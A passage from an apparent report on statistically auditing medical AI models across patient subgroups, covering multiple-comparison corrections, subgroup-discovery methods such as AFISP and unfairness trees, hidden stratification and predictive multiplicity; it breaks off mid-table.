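Tests in an audit are rarely independent. If a model happens to miss several women in the sample, its sensitivity in women will probably look low at both thresholds. False positives therefore tend to cluster, which makes an audit more likely to have none but does not change the average number. With no true gaps, 30 tests produce 1.5 false positives on average and 190 tests produce 9.5.

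An auditor can reduce the number of comparisons by testing for differences across several groups at once, as with Cochran's Q. *KAISEN* similarly uses a single test for each characteristic, based on the largest gap between any two of its groups. Even so, 16 diseases and 15 characteristics make 240 tests, which would produce 12 false positives on average if there were no real gaps and the auditor didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

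### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 of the 8,600 not given it. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, compared with 654 and 869 among everyone else.

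This result could easily have happened by chance. If aspirin worked equally well for everyone, each astrological sign would have about a 6% chance of showing no benefit, and there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of the 12 signs showed none.

Changing the outcome creates another chance of a false finding. EBCTCG, a group that pools the results of breast cancer trials, describes a similar analysis by astrological sign in ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol. When deaths were counted up to the day after treatment began, the drug cut mortality by 71% among Leos and 30% overall, and Leo was the only sign with a significant benefit. When deaths were counted over the first week, the only such sign was Scorpio. An auditor who tries several thresholds or lengths of follow-up can produce false subgroup findings in the same way.

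A false finding about sex is easier to believe than one about star signs, so it is more likely to affect treatment. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of patients with a recent transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The subgroup results suggested that aspirin would not prevent strokes in women, although only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not include women until 1998.

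### One striking gap among six

Vanderlip and Stark (2025), in *Integrating plasma p-tau217 and digital cognitive assessments for early detection*, tested a model on 954 people from the A4 trial, all with amyloid in the brain but no cognitive impairment. The model combined p-tau217, the blood marker that GRAD also uses, with a score from three computerized memory tests and basic details such as age and education. It predicted who would score poorly on a standard set of cognitive tests at the start of the trial, and who would decline unusually far over about two years and about five years.

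Vanderlip and Stark then compared the AUC by sex and by APOE ε4 status for each of these three outcomes. They report that the model predicted decline "significantly better" in the 360 non-carriers than in the 594 carriers, at both two and five years. They give a bootstrap interval for every AUC but describe no test of the differences between subgroups and no correction for the six comparisons. Their March 2025 preprint has the same AUCs and intervals as the later journal version.

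The p-values below were calculated for this report from the paper's published intervals, using the same method as for GRAD's subgroups earlier. For the five-year genotype gap of 0.113, the published intervals (0.821 to 0.937 in non-carriers and 0.692 to 0.836 in carriers) give a standard error of 0.047 and a z of 2.40.

| Outcome | Comparison | AUCs | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score at the start | Men and women | 0.773 and 0.839 | −0.066 | 0.19 |
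| Low score at the start | Non-carriers and carriers | 0.856 and 0.801 | 0.055 | 0.21 |
| Decline over two years | Men and women | 0.744 and 0.712 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| Decline over two years | Non-carriers and carriers | 0.794 and 0.696 | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| Decline over five years | Men and women | 0.804 and 0.788 | 0.016 | 0.81 |
| Decline over five years | Non-carriers and carriers | 0.885 and 0.772 | 0.113 | 0.017 |

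The two-year genotype gap isn't significant even before correction. Its p-value is about the same as those for the two gaps at the start of the trial, which Vanderlip and Stark treat as no real difference. Only the five-year genotype gap needs further examination. Its p-value is approximate because the published intervals are rounded and slightly lopsided, and other reasonable ways of calculating it give values between about 0.014 and 0.025.

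### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual chances, 6 × 0.0083 = 0.05, however the tests are related.

Holm's method controls false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does and sometimes detects more gaps. With six comparisons, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise after the first step because, if the first result is a real gap, only five comparisons could still produce a false positive.

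The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. To keep this rate at 5% across six comparisons, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/6, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/6, and so on up to 6 × 0.05/6. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and declares that result positive, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

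| Comparison, in order of p-value | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype, five years | 0.017 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Genotype, two years | 0.19 | 0.0083 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Sex, at the start | 0.19 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Genotype, at the start | 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Sex, two years | 0.64 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
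| Sex, five years | 0.81 | 0.0083 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

None of the six gaps is statistically significant after correction by any of the three methods. The smallest p-value, 0.017, is above 0.0083, which is the Bonferroni limit for every row and the Holm limit for the first, so Holm stops there. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, every p-value is above the limit for its row. The other ways of calculating the five-year p-value don't change these results.

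The methods give the same answer here because only one p-value is small. If the six p-values were 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.30 and 0.60, one result would be significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Benjamini-Hochberg finds more differences because it gives a weaker guarantee against false positives. At a 5% false discovery rate, about one positive result in 20 may be false on average over many audits, but the share in a single audit can be much higher. An auditor can also weaken the method by adding comparisons that are certain to come out positive. If Vanderlip and Stark had tested four additional gaps that were all obvious, the five-year genotype gap would have ranked fifth of ten and passed, because its p-value limit would have been 5 × 0.05/10 = 0.025.

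Whether the five-year gap is significant also depends on which tests the auditor counts. If the three genotype comparisons were treated as a separate family, the gap's Bonferroni-adjusted p-value would be 3 × 0.017, or about 0.05. If it had been the only planned comparison, 0.017 would have been significant without adjustment. Each choice is defensible if the auditor makes it before seeing the data. Vanderlip and Stark describe their subgroup analyses as post hoc (not planned in advance), so they should count at least all six comparisons.

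A gap that fails the correction may still be real. The ordinary 95% interval for the five-year gap runs from 0.02 to 0.21. The Bonferroni interval, which uses 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96, runs from −0.01 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a very large one. The AUC was lower in carriers for all three outcomes, and GRAD's AUC was also 0.10 lower in carriers in its development cohort. GRAD predicts amyloid rather than decline, so this is only weak support, but a good reason to test the same gap in new patients.

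Correcting for multiple comparisons also can't fix a p-value that was calculated wrongly. Vanderlip and Stark compared the sensitivity of four versions of their model with an analysis of variance on 1,000 bootstrap resamples of each, and got p-values below 0.0001. This treats the resamples as independent studies, the same error as in the mammography audit by Woo and colleagues. P-values that small would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests, but they still wouldn't be reliable evidence about the difference.

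### When subgroups overlap

Tests on overlapping subgroups, such as women and people over 75, partly repeat one another because they share patients. Bonferroni sets its threshold as if each test added a separate chance of error. An auditor can get a less strict threshold by estimating the distribution of the largest test statistic when there are no true performance gaps.

A permutation test does this by shuffling people's characteristics. To compare sensitivity, the auditor randomly reassigns characteristics among the cases, keeping each person's age, sex and genotype together so that the subgroups overlap as before. The auditor then recalculates z for every comparison, records the largest value ignoring sign, and repeats the process several thousand times. An observed gap is significant if its z, ignoring sign, exceeds 95% of these maximums. To compare specificity, the auditor does the same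 with the non-cases. *KAISEN* also shuffles cases and non-cases separately, but then applies Benjamini-Hochberg across its 240 tests.

The gain over Bonferroni depends on how closely the tests are related. For six independent tests, the critical value of z is 2.63, just below Bonferroni's 2.64. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 2.57. In the Vanderlip and Stark study, the comparisons by sex and by genotype are probably almost unrelated, but the three outcomes overlap. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be only two tests, and the critical value would be about 2.24. The five-year gap, with a z of 2.40, would then exceed it. However, a low score at the start and a decline five years later are surely not that closely related.

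Shuffling assumes that the data have identical distributions in every group, a weakness that Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. Two groups can have the same AUC but different spreads of scores, and the difference in spread may cause a permutation test to falsely detect a difference in performance.

The bootstrap doesn't need this assumption. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use it to put a bound on the performance gap in every subgroup at once. They define the gap for a subgroup G as its average performance minus a target, which can be a fixed standard or the average for everyone. In simplified form, the lower bound is

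lower bound for G = observed gap for G − t × s(G),

where s(G) is roughly proportional to the standard error of the gap and t is the same for every subgroup. To find t, the method resamples all the patients and calculates how far each subgroup's gap has moved from its observed value, in units of s(G). It records the largest movement in any subgroup and repeats this several hundred times. For 95% bounds, t is the value that 95% of these largest movements stay below. Overlap needs no special treatment, since a resample that happens to favor older women also shifts the results for all women and all older people.

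As the sample grows, the probability that every bound is correct approaches 95%. An auditor can therefore search all the subgroups for the worst one and still rely on its bound, which isn't true of an ordinary confidence interval. In one simulated example with 4,000 observations, Cherian and Candès applied the method to 1,275 overlapping ranges of a single variable. The same approach would let an auditor examine every possible age band without choosing cut-points.

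The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations with 200 observations, the bounds were all correct at once in 81% to 87% of trials, below the intended 90%. With 1,600 observations, this rose to 88% to 91%. The method also requires a measure that averages over individual patients, as sensitivity and specificity do. AUC averages over pairs of patients, so it doesn't directly meet this requirement.

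Tang and colleagues replace resampling with empirical likelihood. Roughly, they calculate how unevenly they would have to weight the patients to make every gap disappear, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution. This is much faster than the bootstrap, and in their simulations the intervals' coverage was closer to the stated confidence level. But their rule for certifying a model as fair is unsafe. They certify it whenever the test fails to find a significant gap, so a small enough audit would certify almost any model. Cherian and Candès issue a certificate only when the data show that a subgroup's performance is within the tolerance.

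### What correction costs

A stricter limit makes real gaps harder to find. Without correction, an audit needs about 200 cases in each subgroup for an 80% chance of telling 90% sensitivity from 80%. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81, and the same calculation gives

n = (2.81 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 ≈ 330 cases.

At 5% prevalence, that is about 6,700 patients per subgroup instead of 4,000.

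| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction | Bonferroni limit | Cases needed in each subgroup | Chance of finding the gap with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 200 | 81% |
| 6 | 26% | 0.0083 | 300 | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 330 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 370 | 42% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0005 | 470 | 26% |

(The second column assumes independent tests and no true gaps.)

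The first few extra tests increase the required sample size the most. Going from one test to ten adds about 130 cases per subgroup, and going from ten to 100 adds about the same again. An auditor who works with existing records can't add cases, so running more tests means missing more gaps. With 50 cases in each subgroup, the smallest detectable drop from 90% sensitivity is 22 points for a single test and about 30 points for ten.

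### Whether a safety audit should correct

Auditors disagree about whether correcting for multiple comparisons is worth this drawback. Those in favor point to the record of subgroup findings in medicine. Peto argues that doctors and regulators pay far too much attention to differences that chance could easily produce. Patients can suffer as a result, as shown by the years in which US regulators approved aspirin only for men. A false finding about a model can do similar harm. A hospital might stop using a good test in ε4 carriers, or set a separate threshold for them that makes the results worse.

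Opponents of correction argue that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Subgroups are usually too small to provide much statistical power, and correction reduces it further. Correction also seems to penalize thoroughness, because evidence that a model fails older women would count for less if the auditor had also checked ten other groups. These opponents think an audit should report every gap and its interval without correction, and that someone should follow up the worrying ones.

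Suppose an audit makes 20 comparisons, two of which involve real gaps, and has a 50% chance of detecting each real gap without correction. On average, it will flag one real gap and 0.9 false ones. With a Bonferroni correction, it will flag only 0.29 real gaps and 0.05 false ones. The uncorrected list is clearly better for choosing which gaps to check in another hospital's records, since about half of those it flags are real. But that error rate makes it hard to justify withdrawing the model from a group of patients based on the uncorrected list alone.

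Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens after a positive result. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) makes this explicit by separating two kinds of audit, both of which start from a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. "Violation certification" is for formal decisions and limits the chance of declaring a violation when the true gap is within the tolerance. It can be combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to test many subgroups at once. "Sensitivity screening" is for early warnings and accepts more false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer violations.

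Cherian and Candès instead distinguish between flagging a subgroup and certifying that the model performs well on it. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate, so they control the false discovery rate for flags and the family-wise error rate for certificates. In their main example, an audit of a program that predicts reoffending, they allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. By that standard, the five-year gap in the Vanderlip and Stark study would be borderline, because its Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted p-value is about 0.10.

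The effect of multiple testing also depends on the burden of proof. It differs greatly between the optimist and pessimist that Himmelreich and colleagues described, though they set the issue aside. The optimist rejects a model if any subgroup is significantly below the standard. With ten independent subgroups and a 5% error rate per test, a model that only just meets the standard in every subgroup has a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces that chance but lets more bad models through.

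A pessimistic auditor accepts a model only if it performs significantly above the standard in all ten subgroups. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons to protect patients, because a model that is below the standard in one subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing that subgroup's test. But the rule often rejects good models. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing in each subgroup and the tests are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to recruit more patients from small subgroups, but also to propose testing fewer subgroups.

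### Choosing a few comparisons in advance

The usual compromise is for the auditor to name a few primary comparisons before seeing any results, correct for those alone, and report everything else as exploratory. The plan should fix the subgroups, the measure, the threshold and the method of correction, because leaving any of these open makes false findings more likely. With three primary comparisons, such as sensitivity by age, sex and ε4 status at the clinic's own threshold, an audit needs about 260 cases per subgroup to distinguish 90% sensitivity from 80%, compared with 330 for ten comparisons.

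*An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* gives a checklist used by reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. The reviewers check whether researchers tested the difference between subgroups directly, planned the analysis before examining the data (ideally with a predicted direction), and kept the number of subgroup analyses small. Peto, who is stricter, would take a single prespecified analysis with a predicted direction somewhat more seriously than other subgroup results, but he warns that trials with several prespecified analyses can still produce importantly wrong answers.

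For the remaining subgroups, Peto advises relying mainly on the overall result. This suits drug trials better than audits. A drug that prevents deaths in most patients will probably work in a given subgroup too, but a model can easily fail in a group that was scarce in its training data. The published audit should therefore include exploratory results, with their intervals and the total number of comparisons, so that readers can correct for multiple comparisons themselves.

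Replication removes most of the false positives that correction is meant to prevent. If an audit tests 20 comparisons with no true gaps at the 5% significance level, it will find one false positive on average. A second audit that tests only that comparison has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant gap in the same direction. Requiring replication can also exclude real gaps. If each audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

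For the model that Vanderlip and Stark tested, the next step would be a single planned comparison of the five-year AUC in carriers and non-carriers, using new patients. If the true gap is 0.113, a study of the same size would have about a 67% chance of confirming it. But 0.113 was the largest of six gaps, so the true gap is probably smaller. If it is half that size, the chance falls to about 22%, and the new study would need to be several times bigger.

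## Searching for subgroups nobody named in advance

An auditor can plan comparisons only between subgroups that someone has thought of and that can be identified from the data. But a model may fail for a reason unrelated to age, sex or genotype, such as a second illness or the way a technician took an X-ray. Several methods now search a test set for the patients on whom a model performs worst. They examine many more subgroups than a planned audit does, so they have many more chances to find one where the model appears to perform worse only by chance.

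### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor, and a model can do well on the common kinds while missing a rare one. If nobody has labeled the kinds separately, the test results won't show this. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

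One worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labeled the test images for drains. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the model had probably learned to recognize the treatment as well as the disease. It performed worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

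The problem persists in newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models on detecting small pneumothoraces. When the researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, none did better than guessing on images without a chest tube.

Audits of Alzheimer's models can miss groups with poor performance in the same way. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts of patients' decline, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On average, the ranges met this target in groups defined by sex, age, education and race. In groups defined by clinical risk, they fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and among patients with a high score on a dementia severity scale, they contained the true value only 83% of the time.

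Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can label every plausible subgroup in advance or review the model's errors, or an algorithm can search for groups. The first two take a lot of expert time, but the simple clustering algorithm they tried gave mixed results. It worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the pneumothorax images in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The algorithm missed this weakness because the disease made up similar shares of the two clusters (12% and 8%).

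### Readable rules for the worst-performing patients

In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present a search method called AFISP. Its inputs are a model, a test set, a performance measure and a list of characteristics that could define a subgroup. They tried it on a model they had built to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate. The test set covered 60,998 stays at five hospitals, only one of which had supplied training data. The list had 91 characteristics, including age, sex, how the patient was admitted and more than 80 illnesses.

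AFISP first estimates the model's expected error for each patient from the 91 characteristics alone. If it used the actual errors, the worst group would just be the patients the model got wrong. It then takes the 5% of patients with the highest expected error, then the 10%, and so on, and calculates the AUC in each group. The AUC was 0.986 in all patients and 0.919 in the worst 5%. Subbaswamy and colleagues set a minimum of 0.944, the AUC of a baseline model, and the worst 10% was the largest group below it.

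A second algorithm looks for rules of up to three characteristics that distinguish this worst 10% from everyone else. AFISP keeps a rule if, among all patients who match it, the AUC is significantly below the minimum after correction for multiple comparisons and the model's errors are large enough to matter. It kept 13 rules, including these six.

| Rule | Patients | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
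| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.94 |

None of the 13 rules includes age or sex, although both were on the list. Nine combine two characteristics, so auditing one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

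AFISP guards against noise in several ways. For example, it keeps a rule only if the rule appears in at least 2.2% of the decision trees that the second algorithm builds, which removes rules that depend on a few patients. However, AFISP finds and tests its rules on the same patients, so the AUCs in the table are probably somewhat too low.

The significance tests also look wrong. Subbaswamy and colleagues report a corrected p-value below 0.0001 for all 13 rules, but the interval for lung disease without infection extends above the 0.944 minimum. They may have treated their 100 bootstrap resamples as independent observations, as in the mammography audit by Woo and colleagues. When the tests are recalculated from the published intervals, the nine lowest AUCs are clearly below the minimum and the other four are borderline. Even for those nine, the comparison is a little unfair because the minimum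 comes from all patients, while people with respiratory failure have a narrower range of risk, which lowers any model's AUC.

AFISP can also miss subgroups in which a model performs poorly. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared it with Slice Finder, which checks every combination of up to two characteristics. On the hospital data, Slice Finder searched 34,716 combinations and flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP found, though many of the 748 covered nearly the same patients. In simulations with a planted bad subgroup, Slice Finder found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%. The planted subgroup contained a quarter of all patients, and the model's predictions for them were worthless, so AFISP will presumably miss smaller failures more often. However, AFISP is faster, and an exhaustive search becomes impractical with thousands of characteristics.

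### Clusters of similar images

A collection of images may have few recorded characteristics to search. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, instead group images that look alike. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into 15 groups, using these numbers and the audited model's predicted probabilities.

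The clustering doesn't use the true diagnoses, so it can't group images just because the model got them wrong. Bissoto and colleagues also fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another. These safeguards are stronger than AFISP's.

They compared the clusters with groups defined by recorded characteristics (metadata), such as age, sex and other illnesses. On 22,281 chest X-rays, the model's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart was about 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. No metadata group had accuracy that low. On skin images, accuracy was 5% in one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions.

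*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, gives fuller results for the chest X-rays.

| Measure | Range across 15 clusters | Range across metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

(The right-hand column uses the paper's table of results, and its text gives slightly narrower ranges.)

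The gaps between clusters look much larger partly because the method uses the model's predictions to form the clusters. If an auditor put every patient above the threshold into one group, sensitivity there would be 100% and specificity 0%, however good the model was. The worst chest X-ray cluster is close to this, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, and it was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. The skin cluster looks similar, since an accuracy of 5% means that the model wrongly flagged more than 680 of the 721 benign lesions. Knowing where false alarms are concentrated is useful, but these gaps aren't comparable with a gap between men and women.

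Clusters can also be hard to interpret. In the follow-up, the descriptions of seven of the 15 clusters include the word "unknown". *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that groups found in this way may make little clinical sense. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with 15 participants, people shown the same group of images formed different ideas about what kinds of image the model did badly on. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model didn't necessarily do badly on other images that matched it. An auditor who thinks a cluster consists of patients with pacemakers should therefore collect new images of such patients and test the model on them.

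### Trees that split patients where predictions go wrong

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, look for subgroups in which a model's predicted risks are too high or too low. Their "unfairness tree" needs each patient's outcome, predicted risk and characteristics. For each characteristic, it puts the patients in order, for example from youngest to oldest, and calculates

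T is the largest absolute difference, over all cut-points z, between the share of all events at or below z and the share of all predicted risk at or below z.

Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths and 100 patients die. Patients aged 70 or under account for 50 of the predicted deaths but 40 of the actual ones, so the difference at age 70 is 0.10 (50/100 − 40/100). The model overestimates risk in younger patients and underestimates it in older ones.

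To test whether T is larger than expected by chance, the method shuffles the data 500 times, keeping each outcome with its prediction but matching the pair to another patient's characteristics. If any characteristic is significant after a Bonferroni correction, the tree splits the patients on the one with the smallest p-value, at the cut-point where the difference is largest. It then repeats the process within each branch, up to five levels deep.

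Because T compares shares, it does not detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone. A model that underestimates every patient's risk by 10% will produce no splits, so an auditor needs to check overall calibration separately.

Neher and Wolfson simulated 1,000 patients with ten characteristics and made the predictions too high in two overlapping groups, and even higher where they overlapped. The second column shows the predicted risk for a patient in the overlap whose true risk is 38%.

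| Size of the error | Predicted risk | Tree made any split | Tree split on a relevant characteristic | Tree found the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 4.8% | | |
| Small | 41% | 11% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 44% | 36% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Large | 50% | 94% | 92% | 29% |

The false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%. But with 1,000 patients, the tree usually missed moderate errors and rarely identified the combination of characteristics that defined the worst group. It did even worse when the predictions were wrong only for patients who had the event, splitting just 17% of the time when the error was large.

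The real data came from GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Neher and Wolfson used 30,510 of its patients to study six models that predict death within 30 days. They built the models on 20% of the patients, grew the trees on 60% and kept 20% for checking. Patients had received different drugs, and a better drug can make a model's predictions look too high, so the trees used an estimate of each patient's outcome on the older drug, streptokinase.

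All six models had similar AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees showed calibration errors in each. Age, sex, blood pressure and heart failure severity defined subgroups for several of the models. One of the more detailed models underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain had lasted more than an hour, a group that nobody would be likely to name in advance.

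The tree's guards have limits as well:

- **Shuffling.** The 5% error rate applies to each decision to split, rather than to the whole tree. If the first split is real and there are no other differences, each of the two branches still has a 5% chance of a false split, or about 10% in total. The number of shuffles also matters. With 500, the smallest p-value is about 0.002, just low enough for a Bonferroni correction across the 17 characteristics in GUSTO-I. AFISP's list of 91 would need more than 1,800.
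- **Minimum size.** Neher and Wolfson suggest ignoring subgroups of fewer than 50 patients. That is a low bar, since 50 patients would include only two or three cases if 5% have the condition. A minimum number of cases would be safer.
- **Stability.** In the 20% of patients kept for checking, the subgroup errors correlated strongly with the original ones. This is encouraging, but a correlation checks only the pattern. It would be perfect even if every error shrank by half in the new patients.

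Neher and Wolfson themselves describe the estimated errors in the final subgroups as exploratory, because the same patients determined the splits.

### Searching in one group and confirming in another

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% in every subgroup, and an auditor searches 34,716 subgroups, as many as Slice Finder checked, with 50 cases in each. If the subgroups were independent, the worst would have a measured sensitivity of about 70% by chance. Real subgroups overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but a search this large will still find a subgroup with alarmingly low measured sensitivity. In new patients from that subgroup, the model's sensitivity would average 90%.

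The most reliable guard against chance findings is to search in one set of patients, write down the subgroup's definition, and test it in another set. This reduces power. If a subgroup has 200 cases and the auditor keeps half for confirmation, the smallest detectable drop from 90% sensitivity rises from about 10 percentage points to 15, assuming a comparison group of the same size. Splitting fails if the auditor searches again after seeing the confirmation results. When both halves come from the same hospital, a quirk of its records will appear in both, so a confirmed drop in performance may not occur at other hospitals.

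Testing whether a badly calibrated subgroup exists takes less data than identifying it. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) test only for existence. They use some of the patients to train several algorithms to predict the errors in the model's risk estimates. They then rank the remaining patients by predicted error, add up the actual errors (weighted by the predicted ones) from the top of the list down, and record the highest running total. If the predicted errors are only noise, this total will be no higher than in simulated data where the model is correct.

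Their analysis suggests using just enough patients in the search to predict errors reasonably well, and keeping the rest for the test. Trying more algorithms reduces power only slightly. They also developed a version that rotates patients between the search and the test, so that every patient contributes to both. In an audit of a model that predicts death, the procedure had more than twice the power of existing methods.

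An auditor who can't set any patients aside can instead repeat the whole search on data that contain no real differences. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) does this when looking for patients who respond differently to a treatment. It runs the complete search on many simulated datasets and records the smallest p-value from each. A finding in the real data must have a smaller p-value than most of these. For a calibration audit, the auditor could simulate outcomes from the model's predicted risks. Testing only the final subgroup this way would not be enough, because the search produces the false findings.

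Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simpler check on a collection of everyday photographs. They measured how much the model's accuracy varied across real subcategories, such as different kinds of carnivore, and then across random ones. The variance was 66% lower across the random subcategories, so random grouping alone would produce about a third of the variance seen across the real ones.

### Choosing between equally good models

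Suppose two models each detect 900 of 1,000 cases. The first finds 90 of the 100 cases in older women and 810 of the other 900, and the second finds 60 and 840. Both have the same overall sensitivity, but a hospital that chooses the second will miss four times as many cases in older women. Researchers call such disagreement between models that perform equally well overall predictive multiplicity.

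Models that perform equally well overall can disagree on individual images just because they started from different random values. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of each of 20 medical imaging models, changing only the random initial values of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 versions were statistically indistinguishable from the best version of the same model. Yet the share of images on which the 50 versions did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for a blood cell model to 50% for a breast ultrasound model.

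Lockfisch and colleagues did not examine subgroups, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) did. It found that the accuracy of skin-image models varied more from model to model within some skin types than overall. The extra variation was compatible with chance for one skin type with 437 images (p = 0.29), but probably not for another with 798 images (p = 0.03). The researchers call these results exploratory.

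Adu Bonsu's study of 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients is the most detailed subgroup analysis of the problem. It compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a logistic regression. The random forest performed better overall, with an AUC of 0.802 against 0.753, and this gap exceeds the 0.02 that the study allowed between comparable models.

The only clear and adequately powered gap was among the 3,386 heart patients. For the tenth of these patients it ranked at highest risk, the random forest predicted that 45% would die, and 54% did. The logistic regression predicted 25% for its own highest-risk tenth, and 40% died. A hospital using either model would therefore underestimate these patients' risk, and the error would be larger with the logistic regression.

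The results for smaller groups are much less certain. The top-scoring subgroup, heart patients aged 80 and over, had only 581 members, and the interval for its score ran from 0.218 to 0.397. Three-quarters of the subgroups defined by one characteristic had adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. No subgroup met the study's full criteria for high priority, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

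The score counts deaths as well as disagreement, so a subgroup in which 30% of patients die would score about 0.15 even if the two models had the same AUC there. The ranking was also unstable, since the subgroups' scores in the test data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the gaps between the models in a separate set of patients.

A hospital choosing between models with similar overall results should therefore compare them in the subgroups it cares about, using different patients from those in the final audit. Chance tends to inflate the score of a model picked because it did best in a small subgroup, for the same reason that the worst subgroup tends to look worse than it is. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several versions together and sending patients to a doctor when the versions disagree. If a developer instead retrains a single model, even on the same data, the new version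 can fail different patients and needs its own audit.

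## Telling a model fault from a difference between patients

A performance gap that reappears in new patients is probably real, but it may not come from a fault in the model. The two groups of patients may differ in ways that would produce a gap under any model, or the audit's data may be misleading.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues separate model faults from differences between patients by asking how the best possible model would perform. For each patient, this model gives the true share of people with the same inputs who have the condition. It still makes errors, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues show that even this model usually performs unequally across subgroups.

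### One correct rule, two sensitivities

Suppose a blood marker can be low, medium or high, and the risk of disease at each level does not depend on age. A model outputs that risk, and the clinic flags everyone whose risk is 30% or more.

| Marker | Risk at any age | Younger patients | Younger cases | Older patients | Older cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
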